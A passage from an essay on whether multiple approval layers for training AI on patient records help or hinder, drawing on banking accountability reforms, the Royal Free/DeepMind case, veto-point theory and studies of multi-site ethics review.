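The Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards, which investigated the industry's failures, attacked this system in 2013. Rhizome's *Who's on first, what's on second, who's covering third?* (2019) quotes the Commission's finding that the system appeared to have promoted "a wholly misplaced sense of security". In Reputability's summary, the criticism was that the system blurred responsibility and diluted accountability. The consultancy Oliver Wyman, in its response, recalls that the Commission mocked the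 "Maginot Lines of Defence" and complained of endless box-ticking.

The Commission also concluded in *Changing banking for good* (2013) that top bankers had afterwards avoided blame by claiming ignorance or "hiding behind collective decision-making". It added that regulators had rarely got past "an accountability firewall of collective responsibility". The bankers' excuses were much the same as those Thompson examines.

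The Commission reached this judgment by looking back at failures, and did not compare banks that had three lines with banks that had fewer. FMSB, a standards body for financial markets, says in its *3 Lines Model and Risk Register* (2023) that the model "has been a force for good". The lines also monitor a bank's business continuously, whereas an ethics committee usually decides about a project once. The comparison with AI training is closer on the feeling of safety that layers can give than on how the checks are divided.

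Bankers also escaped for reasons other than the number of people involved. The barrister Andrew Green investigated how the regulator had handled the collapse of the bank HBOS. He told the Treasury Committee, which questions financial regulators on behalf of the House of Commons, that enforcement staff had been "very negative" about pursuing senior bankers. He said that if he had to choose one factor, it would probably be that. A regulator that doesn't try to find a responsible person won't find one, even when few people were involved.

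### How concerns get lost between institutions

AI projects can spread responsibility over more organisations than a bank does. In *Can AI be Consentful?* (2025), Giada Pistilli and Bruna Trevelin of the AI company Hugging Face describe how one organisation may collect data with people's consent, a second may train a model on the data and a third may build a product on the model. It is then hard to trace a harmful output to particular data, and each organisation can blame another for not respecting the limits of the original consent. People who join later may also alter the model in ways its first developers never considered.

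Pistilli and Trevelin write mostly about generative AI and consent, and they argue from examples. In one, users of voice assistants had agreed to recordings for improving the service, then learned years later that contractors had been listening to the recordings. It was unclear whether the company or its contractors should answer for it. Approvals for medical data could fail similarly if each committee considered only its own stage. The ethics committee would approve the training, the data access committee would approve the use of the records, and nobody would decide whether a company may later build an insurance product on the model.

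*Beyond the principle-practice gap* (2026) offers some direct evidence that people pass ethical concerns along. Thao Do-Ngoc and Emma Carmel interviewed 14 people who design or govern AI tools used against human trafficking. One developer said ethics was a matter for whoever applies the technology, because its creator cannot know how others will use it. An interviewee who works with intelligence data described "multiple layers of validation" and then left the decision to the courts. Do-Ngoc and Carmel conclude that both had noticed the ethical concern and passed it to someone else.

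Other interviewees did not pass their concerns on but still failed to act on them. A researcher who protects victims' data accepted that someone might one day be able to undo the protection, and was content to deal with that when it happened. Another wanted to spend time with the people who would use a risk tool but had neither the money nor the authority, so it would be wrong to call that shirking. In contrast, a team building a screening tool for workers had the time and the power to settle a question itself. It decided not to collect photographs, even though frontline staff wanted them, because the risk of harm was too great.

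Fourteen interviews about trafficking cannot show how often this happens on medical projects, and people's accounts of their work may differ from what they did. But the interviews suggest that a concern is easily lost when the person who notices it can assume that someone at a later stage will deal with it.

### The Royal Free hospital and DeepMind

In 2015 the Royal Free London NHS Foundation Trust, a hospital group, began sending Google-owned DeepMind identifiable records on about 1.6 million patients. DeepMind was building Streams, an app to alert doctors to sudden kidney injury. Streams used an existing NHS formula rather than a trained model, so the case concerns a developer's access to records, not AI training itself.

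The trust considered the transfer to be for patients' direct care. Hospitals can usually share records for a patient's own care on the assumption that the patient would agree. As the trust's data processor, DeepMind handled the data on the trust's instructions and relied on the trust to have a legal basis for sharing them. Fiona Caldicott, the National Data Guardian, who advised the health service on confidentiality, disagreed with the trust in a letter of February 2017. She thought the purpose of the transfer was to test the app, and that patients would not reasonably have expected it.

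The other safeguards depended on that first judgment about direct care. If the work was care and not research, it did not need review by an ethics committee, and if patients had implicitly agreed, it did not need review by the Confidentiality Advisory Group. Neither body reviewed the transfer. According to the Information Commissioner's Office, the trust assessed the effects on privacy only after DeepMind had the data. This was close to what Sagan calls a common-mode error, because one mistake about the kind of project removed several checks at once. Adding two more committees that relied on the same judgment would not have helped, because the project would have bypassed them too.

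In July 2017 the Information Commissioner's Office ruled that the trust had broken data protection law. It found that the trust had not told patients enough, and was not persuaded that testing the app required so many records. It held the trust responsible as the data controller, not DeepMind. The trust had to establish a proper legal basis, complete a privacy assessment and commission an audit, but was not fined. In December 2024 the Court of Appeal rejected a compensation claim against Google and DeepMind on behalf of all 1.6 million patients, because it could not assume that every one of them had a case.

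Hardly anybody independent had approved the transfer, so this affair is a poor example of too many approvers, although critics of multiple approvals sometimes cite it. The regulator could identify the responsible organisation fairly easily because the law had already assigned the role of data controller. Even so, no penalty was imposed, patients received no compensation, and no individual answered for the decision.

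### One named owner among many reviewers

Defenders of layered review can reasonably reply that a project with ten reviewers can still have one owner, a named person who answers for the decision to go ahead and cannot pass that duty to anyone else. Thompson proposes something similar. He would appoint overseers to watch an organisation's structure and correct its weaknesses, so that people know whom to blame if the weaknesses remain. He admits this means "creating more hands", though with more precise duties, so citing him in favour of fewer approvers leaves out half of his argument.

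British banking has tried the idea on a large scale. The Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards wanted every key responsibility in a bank assigned to a specific senior person, who would keep it even after delegating the work or sharing the decision. In a debate recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Banking* (2013), a member of the Commission expected this to end "the Macavity defence", named after T. S. Eliot's cat, who is never at the scene of the crime. In its *Response to the Final Report of the Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards* (2013), the Bank of England accepted that delegation must not dilute the responsibility of the most senior people, but warned that proving individual fault would not be straightforward.

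The Senior Managers Regime began in March 2016. Each senior manager has a written statement of responsibilities, and the bank keeps a map of who is responsible for what. The Commission had wanted managers to have to prove that they took reasonable steps to prevent a failure in their area. Parliament dropped that requirement before it took effect, so the regulator must prove that a manager did not.

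One case resembles that of an approver who trusts someone else's check. In 2018 the bank TSB moved its customers to a new computer system, and many of them could not get into their accounts. In 2023 the Prudential Regulation Authority, the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, fined TSB's former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620. It found that he had not done enough to make sure the system's supplier was ready, although the supplier had given assurances. He was fined even though many other people had worked on the move or reviewed it. Under a similar rule, a hospital executive could not avoid responsibility simply by pointing to an ethics committee's letter.

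Evidence that the regime changed behaviour is weaker. In the Prudential Regulation Authority's 2020 evaluation, about 95% of surveyed firms reported a positive effect on individual conduct. But firms have an obvious reason to tell their regulator that its rules work, and there was no similar group of British banks outside the regime to compare them with. Regulators have imposed few penalties under it, which could mean that managers became more careful or that their faults remained hard to prove. Economists had predicted in NIESR's *Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards* that everything would depend on the precise standards, enforceability and sanctions.

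The regime also turned out to be slow and laborious, partly because the regulators must approve senior managers before they start work. In July 2025 the Treasury proposed to halve the overall burden. It wanted to require advance approval for fewer roles and to remove the separate certification rules for less senior staff from legislation. The regulators proposed more flexibility for temporary replacements and planned to finalise their first changes in 2026. These proposals would reduce approvals while still making a named person answer for each important area, which suggests that approval and responsibility are easier to separate than critics of layered review suppose.

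For an AI project, the owner could be an executive at the lead organisation, with the power to stop the training and a duty to know what each reviewer did and did not examine. A title alone would achieve little. NHS trusts already had senior information risk owners in 2015, and the Royal Free's records still went to DeepMind. The owner would need to see the reviewers' reasons as well as their decisions. In a project with five data controllers, the hospitals would also have to agree on what the owner could decide for them.

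Naming one person as responsible does more to establish who must answer for a decision than to make everyone review it carefully. That person has a strong reason to check, but committee members can still skim unless the person asks them awkward questions. Naming someone could also lead to more approvals. In *The Risk Management of Everything* (2004), Power warned that professionals who fear blame put their energy into protecting themselves. An executive who may have to prove that they took reasonable steps can collect another committee's approval as evidence. If the executive risks a fine for a leak but faces no penalty when a useful model goes untrained, the safest decision for them will often be to refuse.

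## The case that every added layer is another veto

Critics describe each approval layer as a veto point, a stage where one actor can stop a decision process. Political scientists developed the concept to explain why governments often fail to do things that almost everyone involved supports. An executive who fears blame can stop a project, and so can every committee whose approval it needs. Critics worry less about harmful projects that get through than about useful ones that never start.

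### Seventy agreements in Oakland

In 1966 the Economic Development Administration, an American federal agency, set out to create about 3,000 jobs in Oakland, California, mainly for unemployed people from minorities. It offered about $23 million for public works, including an aircraft hangar and a terminal, and expected a private company to expand there and hire local people. *The EDA in Oakland*, a retrospective on the case, reports that the money was available, local leaders seemed willing and there was little open conflict. Yet after several years the program had produced almost no results.

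In *Implementation*, first published in 1973, Pressman and Wildavsky (1984) blamed the programme's problems on causes "of a prosaic and everyday character". They counted 30 decision points that the work had to pass, which required 70 separate agreements. Even supporters delayed the programme because they had other commitments, disagreed about who should lead it or had to follow different legal procedures.

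Pressman and Wildavsky then asked how likely such a programme was to succeed if every agreement had the same chance and none affected the others. The calculation is the one for a series review, in which the chances multiply. Recalculated for the four probabilities they considered, the results are:

| Chance of each agreement | Chance of getting all 70 | Number of agreements that brings the chance below half |
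|---|---|---|
| 80% | about 1 in 6 million | 4 |
| 90% | about 1 in 1,600 | 7 |
| 95% | 2.8% | 14 |
| 99% | 49% | 69 |

A programme that needs enough separate agreements will probably fail, even if each one is 99% likely. Pressman and Wildavsky's *Implementation* makes this argument, and its subtitle includes the phrase "Why It's Amazing that Federal Programs Work at All".

The table's results follow from assumed probabilities. Alexander (1989), in *Improbable Implementation*, found no empirical basis for them and concluded that the paradox depends on the model's assumptions and computations.

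Applying the table to AI training also requires care about which agreements to count. The five-hospital project involves about 14. The ethics committee, the Health Research Authority, the data access committee and the security team must each agree, and each hospital must agree twice, once on data protection and once on whether it can supply the records. If each agreement were 95% likely, the team would have a 49% chance of getting all of them. But it could still train a model if one hospital declined, and its chance of getting the four shared approvals and at least four hospitals is 75%. Counting every agreement as a veto overstates the risk when some refusals would only make the project smaller. Losing a hospital may still matter a lot if it treats most of the region's minority patients.

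### Trying again

Elinor Bowen replied in 1982 that Pressman and Wildavsky had made too little use of probability theory. They had multiplied the chances as though the agreements were independent and each could be attempted only once. Bowen also considered repeated attempts and agreements that influence one another, and reached a much more optimistic conclusion.

Suppose a sound project must pass six layers, each with an 80% chance of approving it. The project has a 26% chance of passing them all. If the team can reapply once to any layer that refuses, with the same odds, that chance rises to 78%. Bundling the six agreements into two packages, each with an 80% chance of approval, would raise it to 64%. Early approvals can also make later ones more likely. If the first layer's approval made each of the other five 95% likely to agree, the project would have a 62% chance. Finally, the team could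 ask for less. Without the doctors' letters, the five-hospital project might not need some of its approvals.

Bowen's tactics work for harmful projects too. If each of the six layers has a 40% chance of approving a harmful project, the project has a 0.4% chance of passing them all on the first attempt. Allowing a second attempt at each layer raises this to about 7%. Resubmission is less worrying than these figures suggest if the team repairs the defect before it reapplies, which is often why a committee sends a project back. Bandwagons are harder to defend, because if six layers do little to block projects when the later ones usually follow the earlier ones, the later ones also check little.

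### Who gains from a veto point

Veto points also affect who has influence. *Institutions, Veto Points, and Policy Results* (Immergut, 1990) compares attempts to reform health insurance in Switzerland, France and Sweden. In 1929, government programmes in all three countries only subsidised voluntary insurance. By 1970, France had national health insurance and controls on doctors' fees. Sweden had both, and had also put its hospital doctors on salary. Swiss politicians had repeatedly tried and failed to enact national insurance.

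Immergut argues that doctors' success in resisting reform depended on whether opponents could overturn a decision at a later point. Greater power among Swiss doctors doesn't explain the difference between countries. Sweden had the fewest doctors per person, which should have strengthened their bargaining position, and over 90% of them belonged to a single association, yet they were the least successful at resisting reform. Swedish governments had secure majorities in parliament, so doctors had nowhere to appeal once ministers had decided. In France, unstable majorities let doctors appeal to members of parliament, until the government found a way round parliament. In Switzerland, opponents could demand a referendum.

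In 1949 Swiss voters rejected a law on X-rays to combat tuberculosis and compulsory insurance for people with low incomes, even though one chamber of parliament had passed it unanimously and the other with only three votes against. In Swiss referendums, people who expected to bear the costs of a law turned out in greater numbers than those who expected to benefit. Later governments tried to avoid referendums by giving organised groups what they wanted in advance. The drafters of a reform announced in 1961 left out compulsory insurance from the start to avoid a vote. Chiropractors, who had collected nearly 400,000 signatures, won coverage under the same reform on equal terms with physicians, despite protests from the Swiss Medical Association.

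A research team may behave similarly. If it expects one of the five hospitals to object to the doctors' letters, it may leave the letters out of the application, and the hospital's influence won't appear in any record of refusals. A hospital could also bargain, for example by delaying its agreement until the team offered it a share of any income from the model. The comparison is weaker for ethics committees, which are supposed to apply standards and have no benefits of their own to negotiate.

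### When another veto changes nothing

*Decision Making in Political Systems* (Tsebelis, 1995) defines a veto player as a person or body that must agree before a policy can change. Adding veto players can make the status quo harder to change, but *Veto Players and Institutional Analysis* (Tsebelis, 2000) shows that the existing players may already "absorb" a new one, so that its veto makes no difference.

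An invented example shows why. A scale measures how much of a patient's record researchers may use, from 0 for nothing to 10 for everything, and the current rule is 2. Each committee has a preferred point and supports any proposal closer to it than the current rule is. A committee that prefers 4 would support anything between 2 and 6, and one that prefers 8 would support anything above 2. Both must agree, so they can move the rule to any point between 2 and 6. The table adds more committees to this pair, one at a time.

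| Points that the committees prefer | Changes that all of them support |
|---|---|
| 4 and 8 | between 2 and 6 |
| 4, 5 and 8 | between 2 and 6 |
| 3, 4 and 8 | between 2 and 4 |
| 1, 4 and 8 | none |

The committee at 5 makes no difference because it is between the other two. The committees that prefer a proposal to the current rule are all on the same side of the midpoint between the proposal and the rule. If the committees at 4 and 8 are both on that side, every committee between them is too. An extra veto can therefore narrow the possible changes only if the new committee's preference falls outside the range the others already cover. Even then it may not. A committee at 9 would change nothing, since it would also support everything between 2 and 6.

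Tsebelis uses the French presidency as an example. The president can refuse to sign government decrees, but this power hardly matters when the president and the parliamentary majority belong to the same political camp. When President Mitterrand faced a right-wing majority and refused to sign the government's decrees, the government had to take the same measures through parliament as ordinary laws.

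In principle, a second ethics committee with the same standards as the first adds no new constraint. A security team or a panel that represents minority patients judges projects by different standards, so it is much more likely to reject projects that the others would accept. These layers also have the best claim to add protection, so removing the constraint means losing some of that protection.

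But the committees in the model never make mistakes and decide instantly. Even if two real committees have identical standards, the second may refuse a sound project by chance, or catch something harmful that the first overlooked. Both effects come from human error, so they occur only to the extent that committees apply their shared standards inconsistently. The second committee also adds waiting time, even when it agrees with every decision the first made.

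A veto gives less power than it may seem to, because someone else usually drafts the proposal. Tsebelis finds that a player who can make a take-it-or-leave-it offer gets its preferred outcome among those the others will accept. In the example with committees at 4 and 8, a research team that wanted everything would ask for a little less than 6, and both committees would agree. Real committees can weaken this advantage by attaching their own conditions.

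Changing the voting rule can also replace many individual vetoes with a single collective one. Governments in what became the European Union mostly decided by unanimity until 1987, when they began allowing more decisions by a qualified majority, which is larger than a simple majority but short of unanimity. Tsebelis credits this change with the passage of hundreds of laws and the completion of the single market within five years.

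The five hospitals could try something similar with a joint board. If each hospital independently had a 90% chance of supporting a sound project, all five would agree on 59% of such projects, while a simple majority would approve 99%. If each had a 40% chance of supporting a harmful project, all five would agree on 1% of those, while a majority would approve 32%. Majority voting would therefore approve many more sound projects than unanimity, but also many more harmful ones. It would also be legally awkward, because a hospital that voted against a project would still be the data controller for its own patients' records.

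### Why reviewers may lean towards refusal

Critics of vetoes also suspect that reviewers are too strict. Because a leak attracts more blame than the loss of a useful model, a cautious reviewer may refuse projects that would do more good than harm on average.

Suppose a leak would do 20 times as much harm as a successful model would do good, and that every project ends in one or the other. A project is then worth approving if its chance of a leak is below about 4.8%. A reviewer who feels the whole harm of a leak but only a tenth of the benefit of success would approve it only if the chance were below about 0.5%. This reviewer would refuse every project with a risk between those two figures, even after assessing the risk perfectly. Adding more reviewers with the same incentives would not correct the error.

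The veto argument fits badly with the complaint that having many approvers leaves nobody responsible. If no committee member will be held responsible, none has much to fear from approving a harmful project. No individual answered for the Royal Free's transfer of records to DeepMind, for example. Reviewers might still fear a public scandal even if it would never lead to a penalty, so both complaints could be partly true. But a critic who makes both needs to explain why fear of blame makes reviewers timid but not careful, and one possible answer is that refusing a project takes less work than checking it.

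Reviewers also have reasons to approve. A hospital may want the income or prestige that research brings, and members of a local committee may not want to offend a powerful colleague. Whether these pressures outweigh the fear of blame probably varies between committees, so a leaning towards refusal is plausible but can't be assumed of reviewers in general.

### Why layers accumulate

People who create a committee after a scandal can point to it to show that they acted. Most of the burdens it creates fall later, on research teams and on patients who don't know what they have missed. Anyone who abolishes a committee risks blame for the next leak, even if the committee would not have prevented it. Its members and staff are also likely to defend it because they know what it does and believe in its purpose.

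Tsebelis observes that "institutions are sticky". In his theory, one reason is that removing a veto changes the status quo, so the people who hold vetoes may have to agree to it. For example, any one of five hospitals could refuse to replace its separate data protection decision with a shared one. The Swiss referendums suggest another obstacle, since people who expected a loss were more likely to vote than people who expected a gain. A committee's supporters would lose something definite if it closed, while the gains from faster research would be spread across many future patients.

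Layers sometimes disappear, as the separate legal checks at English hospitals did. A veto point can also weaken while the institution survives. Immergut describes how conservatives long used Sweden's upper house to block reform, until Social Democratic election victories made it a source of stability for the party's governments. Similarly, if the five hospitals adopted common data protection standards, their separate decisions would become less of an obstacle, although each would still take time.

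### Whose interests the status quo serves

Defenders of patient confidentiality can accept much of this argument but deny that it identifies a fault, because they think the default should be not to use the records. Patients gave their doctors this information to get treatment, and a right to confidentiality would offer little protection if it gave way whenever someone expected a large enough benefit. Tsebelis takes no general position on whether change should be easy, but says that a commitment to non-interference may be better where the status quo is desirable, as with established civil rights.

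This is a good argument for a demanding standard and for putting the burden of proof on the research team, but it does less to justify many layers. One committee can apply a strict standard, and a refusal that depends on which committee read the application doesn't protect anyone's rights. Most health systems also allow exceptions to the presumption against use, letting ethics committees waive consent when the risk is small and the research important. If a project meets those conditions, an arbitrary refusal by a fifth reviewer doesn't serve the purpose of the rule.

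The status quo also affects people unequally. Under Switzerland's voluntary system, voters with high incomes had little to gain from compulsory insurance, and poorer people, who had more at stake, voted less. When hospitals refuse to let researchers use their records, patients who fear exposure gain some security, but patients whose illness a model might have predicted lose a chance of better care. These are often the same people, but not always. Someone with a stigmatised condition has more to fear from a leak than most, while someone with a rare disease may depend on research that combines records from many hospitals. Companies that already hold large datasets may also benefit, because the refusal keeps out competitors.

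It also matters what the hospitals will do without the new model. Tsebelis notes that being able to decide becomes necessary when failing to agree leaves things worse than before. If the five hospitals turned down the university team, they might keep predicting readmissions as they do now, or they might buy a commercial model trained on patients in another country, which could make worse predictions for their own. If they bought the commercial model, their refusal would have kept patients' records out of the university's model but exposed those patients to the commercial model's mistakes.

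## Does a second review find what the first one missed?

An extra approval layer protects patients only if its reviewers catch something that earlier reviewers let through. Much of the evidence on whether they do comes from American hospitals. For decades, a study at forty hospitals usually went to about forty IRBs. They all read much the same protocol, so researchers could compare their replies.

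These local reviews differ from a series review in the effect of a refusal. Saginur points out in *Ethics review of multi-centre trials* that when one of many local committees refuses a study, only its own hospital drops out, and the sponsor can carry on elsewhere. Similarly, each of the five English hospitals' data protection decisions covers only that hospital's records. Comparing local committees therefore reveals little about how often extra layers stop a project altogether. It is more useful for learning what several reviewers with the same job notice in the same documents.

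### Protocols with known flaws

It is easier to tell whether a committee missed something when the problems are known in advance, as they were in an experiment Jerry Goldman and Martin Katz published in 1982. According to the National Academies' *Selected Studies of IRB Operations*, they submitted the same three protocols to 32 IRBs at major universities with medical colleges, and 22 took part. Each protocol raised serious ethical issues, had flaws in its scientific design and came with an incomplete consent form.

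A substantial number of the committees approved the flawed designs. They objected to the consent forms much more reliably, but did not consistently identify the same deficiencies. This gives some support to layered review. If one committee notices that a form leaves out a risk and another notices that it leaves out the right to withdraw, a team that has to satisfy both will produce a better form than it would for either committee alone.

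The results on design are harder to interpret. The chair of one participating IRB objected that judging scientific design was not part of a committee's job. If the chair was right, some of those approvals were not mistakes. But any number of additional committees with the same view of their job would also have approved the designs.

Better evidence for a second review comes from the Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments, an American inquiry into Cold War experiments that also examined current research. It sampled 125 protocols that federal agencies had approved and funded between 1990 and 1993. Two people reviewed the documents for each protocol and rated their ethical concerns from 1 (none) to 5 (serious). They gave 14% of the protocols (about 17) a 4 or 5, and another 18% a 3. Every study rated 4 or 5 exposed its participants to more than minimal risk. One fault that led to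 worse ratings was a consent form suggesting that patients might benefit from an experimental drug when this was highly unlikely.

So a second review can find problems in research that has already passed a first. But unlike a hospital committee working through its monthly agenda, these readers had set out to look for ethical problems, and at least one of the two always belonged to the inquiry. Nobody checked how often their concerns were mistaken. The result is a good argument for occasionally having well-prepared readers audit approved projects, but a weaker one for sending every project to another routine committee.

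### What disagreement can and cannot prove

In most same-protocol studies, researchers planted no flaw and only measured how much the committees differed. For *Problematic variation in local institutional review of a multicenter genetic epidemiology study* (2003), McWilliams, Hoover-Fong and colleagues surveyed the 42 centres in a genetic study of cystic fibrosis. The IRBs at the 31 centres that replied rated the study's risk anywhere from minimal to high. Seven gave it an expedited review, which doesn't need a full committee meeting, and 24 gave it a full review. Fifteen required at least two separate consents, and ten did not require children to give their own agreement. The most common concern, raised by about half of the IRBs, was the genetic side of the research. Committees that review AI projects on genomes may well differ in the same way.

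Lee Green and colleagues reported an even wider spread in 2006. They had designed an observational study to qualify for expedited review and took it to 43 primary care clinics run by the US Department of Veterans Affairs. Ten sites gave it an expedited review, 31 required a full review, one exempted it from review, and one rejected it as too risky.

Results like these don't prove that repeated review is worthless, though critics often treat them as proof. A second committee can catch what the first missed only if the two sometimes disagree. For layered review to work, the stricter committee also has to be right. When one IRB rates a genetic study as high risk and another rates it as minimal risk, either the first is wasting the researchers' time or the second is being careless with its patients, and the disagreement alone doesn't show which.

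Checking approved documents against an outside standard sometimes reveals what the first review missed. *Variability among institutional review boards' decisions* (2001) compares the consent forms that 16 IRBs approved for one trial of ventilator settings in patients with acute lung injury. Only three of the forms contained all the basic elements that federal regulations require. The other 13 had 25 omissions in total, and two of them lacked four elements each.

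By that standard, most of the committees had made a mistake. A second committee could have corrected the form if it tended to overlook different elements, but it might have missed the same one if both committees had started from a template that left it out.

*Challenges in institutional ethical review process and approval*, published in 2024, describes what local committees at hospitals in lower- and middle-income countries required of PARITY, a study of acutely ill children. Of 62 sites, 47 required a full committee meeting, and 22 of 67 required a legal review. Only 12 of 67 would accept another institution's approval without reviewing the study themselves.

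The requirements may also have influenced which hospitals took part. Of the 44 sites whose committee agreed to waive consent, 37 joined the study, compared with 8 of the 16 whose committee did not. The two groups may have differed in other ways, such as how many research staff they had. But if the waiver decision caused the gap, a strict committee at one hospital could keep that hospital's patients out of a model's training data even though the project went ahead elsewhere.

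### What the extra reviews changed

Comparing the documents before and after local review is a more direct test than counting verdicts. William Burman and colleagues did this in 2003 with consent forms from tuberculosis research at about 25 sites. Bernard Ravina and colleagues did it in 2010 for a trial of coenzyme Q10 and vitamin E in Parkinson's disease, where 37 of the 42 sites used their own IRB. Ravina's team counted only changes that altered a form's meaning, and had three people, including an IRB member, classify them. Check (2021), in *Literature Review*, summarises the Parkinson's study. Green's team recorded what each veterans' site asked it to revise.

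| Research under review | Changes that might protect people better | Changes to wording or standard text | Changes for the worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tuberculosis | 1.7% of changes were potentially relevant to every site, and 1.5% reflected local issues | Most of the rest | New errors and more complicated forms |
| Parkinson's disease | No substantive change to the protocol; 24% of consent changes concerned the trial itself | 76% of consent changes were the institution's standard language | Longer forms that were harder to read |
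| Veterans' clinics | 12% of sites required any procedural or substantive revision | Most resubmissions | 12 sites requested, and 2 insisted on, provisions that increased the risk to participants |

The typical tuberculosis form came back with 46 or 47 changes. If the overall percentages applied to it, only one or two of those changes had a clear bearing on the people in the study. The Parkinson's forms averaged 5.2 changes each, but that count leaves out edits that didn't change the meaning, so the two figures aren't comparable.

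A supporter of local review could reply that one useful change per form is worth having, since many sites together might suggest a good number of improvements. Saginur describes a version of this argument by two Canadian authors, Enzle and Schmaltz, who thought that having more people review a trial would make it more likely that somebody identified a key problem. Saginur notes that they offered no data. However, a local committee changes only its own hospital's form, so participants at the other hospitals still sign the old version unless someone collects the good suggestions and passes them on. The five English data protection officers could waste their best ideas in the same way if each wrote only to the research team about one hospital's records.

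Other studies found little effect on the research itself. *The Cost of Institutional Review Board Procedures in Multicenter Observational Research* reports that nine sites in one study exchanged over 15,000 pages of material without substantially changing any essential procedure. *Clinical Research in Vulnerable Populations*, from 2015, is closer to a series review, because 35 IRBs received two studies only after the coordinating centres' own IRBs had approved them. The later IRBs mostly edited consent documents and requested few protocol amendments.

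So many reviews may have changed so little because the committees missed real defects, or because the protocols had few left to find. A trial has usually been through scientific review and one ethics committee before it reaches the others. If the protocol is sound, 37 committees that find nothing wrong with it have made no mistake. The nine-site study was observational and low-risk, so unsurprisingly no participant came to harm. To tell the two explanations apart, researchers would need to know how many defects remained, as Goldman and Katz did.

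Committees may also review consent forms poorly the first time. In a study of 61 American institutions published in 1978, Bradford Gray and colleagues found that IRBs often modified the forms, but the modified versions did not differ significantly from the originals in average readability or completeness. If a first committee's edits achieve so little, a second committee's probably won't achieve much more.

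In a 2011 systematic review, Lura Abbott and Christine Grady found 43 empirical studies of American IRBs. Many documented inconsistency and inefficiency, but none measured how effectively IRBs protect people. Check found 35 relevant articles, 22 of which were commentary. Of the 13 empirical articles, ten dealt with the barriers to using an outside committee and only three with how multiple local reviews perform. Check observes that the literature concentrates more on efficiency than on quality.

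Nearly all of this work is also old. Since 2018, American rules have increasingly required federally funded studies at several sites to use a single IRB, so researchers there have fewer chances to repeat the comparison. Many of the committees' edits were to consent forms, which a project that trains a model on old records may not have. With no consent form to edit, a second ethics committee for the university team's readmission model might look harder at the list of data fields, or it might rewrite the notice on the hospital's website.

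### Twenty-three committees and one consent form

The best-known case of many committees approving the same wording is SUPPORT, an American trial of oxygen treatment in extremely premature infants. Too much oxygen can damage a premature baby's eyes, and too little can cause brain damage or death. The researchers randomly assigned infants to a higher or a lower range of blood oxygen. According to Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group that criticises the trial, 1,316 infants took part at about two dozen institutions between 2005 and 2009. Infants in the lower range were more likely to die, and those in the higher range were more likely to develop a serious eye disease.

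Stark (2013), in *Human Subjects Case Unfolds*, reports that 23 institutional review boards (IRBs) approved the study. The IRB at the lead institution, the University of Alabama at Birmingham, seems to have been the first to approve a two-and-a-half-page consent template, which the other institutions then used. The federal Office for Human Research Protections (OHRP) later noted in a letter to the university that Yale's IRB was among those that approved the study.

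OHRP received a complaint about the trial in May 2011, according to HHS OIG, the inspector general of the US health department. In March 2013, OHRP ruled that the trial had broken the rules on informed consent, citing a "failure to describe the reasonably foreseeable risks of blindness, neurological damage and death" (quoted in Hurley and Avrakotos). OHRP found similar faults in the consent documents from all the sites.

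Many ethicists and the trial's investigators think that OHRP was wrong and the committees were right. An essay published by The Hastings Center, a bioethics institute, argues that doctors were uncertain about the best oxygen level when the researchers designed the trial. It says OHRP agreed on that point, since OHRP objected to the consent forms and not to the design. In *Usual Care and Informed Consent in Clinical Trials of Oxygen Management*, Cortés-Puch, Wesley and colleagues (2016) set out to test a related defence. Defenders considered the consent adequate because both target ranges fell within the range commonly recommended for such infants.

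Critics reply that the trial determined which part of that range an infant would be in, when a doctor might have chosen differently. They say parents needed to know that this could affect their child's survival or sight. Public Citizen reports that 45 doctors, bioethicists and other scholars criticised the forms in a letter to *The New England Journal of Medicine*.

In 2014, OHRP confirmed its view that parents had not received adequate notice of the risks, according to Public Citizen's *Exposing dangerous flaws in a clinical trial*. The next year, a federal court ruled against families who had sued, deciding that they could not prove the trial had injured their children. The journal's editors considered the ruling a vindication of the investigators and the IRBs, but Carome (2015) disagreed in *The New England Journal of Medicine Continues to Defend Unethical Clinical Trial*. The ruling did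 not settle whether the consent forms were adequate. OHRP sent the university another determination letter about the trial in May 2025.

If the defenders are right, the first committee decided correctly and the later ones added nothing on this point. If OHRP is right, 23 committees made the same mistake, and it is very hard to believe that they did so independently. With each committee having an independent 60% chance of noticing the missing risks, all 23 would miss them about once in 1.4 billion trials. Even with a 10% chance each, all 23 would miss them only 9% of the time. Either almost no committee could have caught the problem, or something led them to the same answer.

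In a follow-up letter of June 2013, OHRP (2013) suggested one possible cause when it acknowledged "widespread misunderstanding about the risks" that researchers must disclose in certain kinds of trial. Committees that share a misunderstanding of the rules will approve the same form, however carefully they read it.

Stark offers another explanation from her research inside IRBs. Members were reluctant to demand major changes to the standard consent text of a study with many sites, because every other IRB would then have to approve the change, which would delay the study. A committee may therefore notice a defect and let it pass. Members also knew that critics accused them of causing deaths through delay. In 2012 the physician Simon Whitney had cited SUPPORT to argue that IRBs hold up research needlessly by requiring things like documented consent.

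A hospital that joins an AI project late faces much the same pressure. If four other hospitals have already accepted the shared impact assessment, objecting to one paragraph means reopening their decisions.

### Shared blind spots in the arithmetic

The earlier calculation assumed that layers make their errors independently. This assumption fails when the layers share a blind spot, meaning that they all miss a defect for the same reason. Sagan called this kind of failure a common-mode error.

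Suppose that 30% of harmful projects have a defect that no layer can detect, perhaps because the application form has no question about it. If one layer still catches 60% of all harmful projects, it must catch 60 of every 70 with detectable defects, or about 86%. Three such layers would miss hardly any of those projects, but they would miss all of the other 30%.

| Layers | Harmful projects missed if errors are independent | Harmful projects missed if 30% are invisible to every layer |
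|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 40% |
| 2 | 16% | 31.4% |
| 3 | 6.4% | 30.2% |
| 5 | 1.0% | 30.0% |

A regulator who looked only at the first layer's record could not tell the two columns apart, because both start with 40%. The difference appears only when a second layer reviews the projects the first approved.

With a shared blind spot, extra layers also block many more sound projects for each harmful one they catch. In the earlier example of 1,000 projects, the second layer blocked about 18 sound projects for each harmful one it caught. With the blind spot it catches only 1.7 harmful projects, so the ratio rises to about 51. For the third layer, it rises from 41 to about 324. These ratios may be too high, because reviewers who share blind spots might also share mistaken objections. A second committee would then mostly refuse projects that the first had already refused, so it would block fewer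 additional sound ones.

The 30% is invented, and the conclusion depends heavily on it. If only 10% of harmful projects were invisible to everyone, three layers would miss about 13%, far less than the 40% one layer would miss. None of the same-protocol studies measured the share that is invisible to everyone. The varied objections in Goldman and Katz's experiment suggest that one committee can often see what another overlooks, at least in a consent form. OHRP's account of SUPPORT suggests that a whole system of committees can miss something important.

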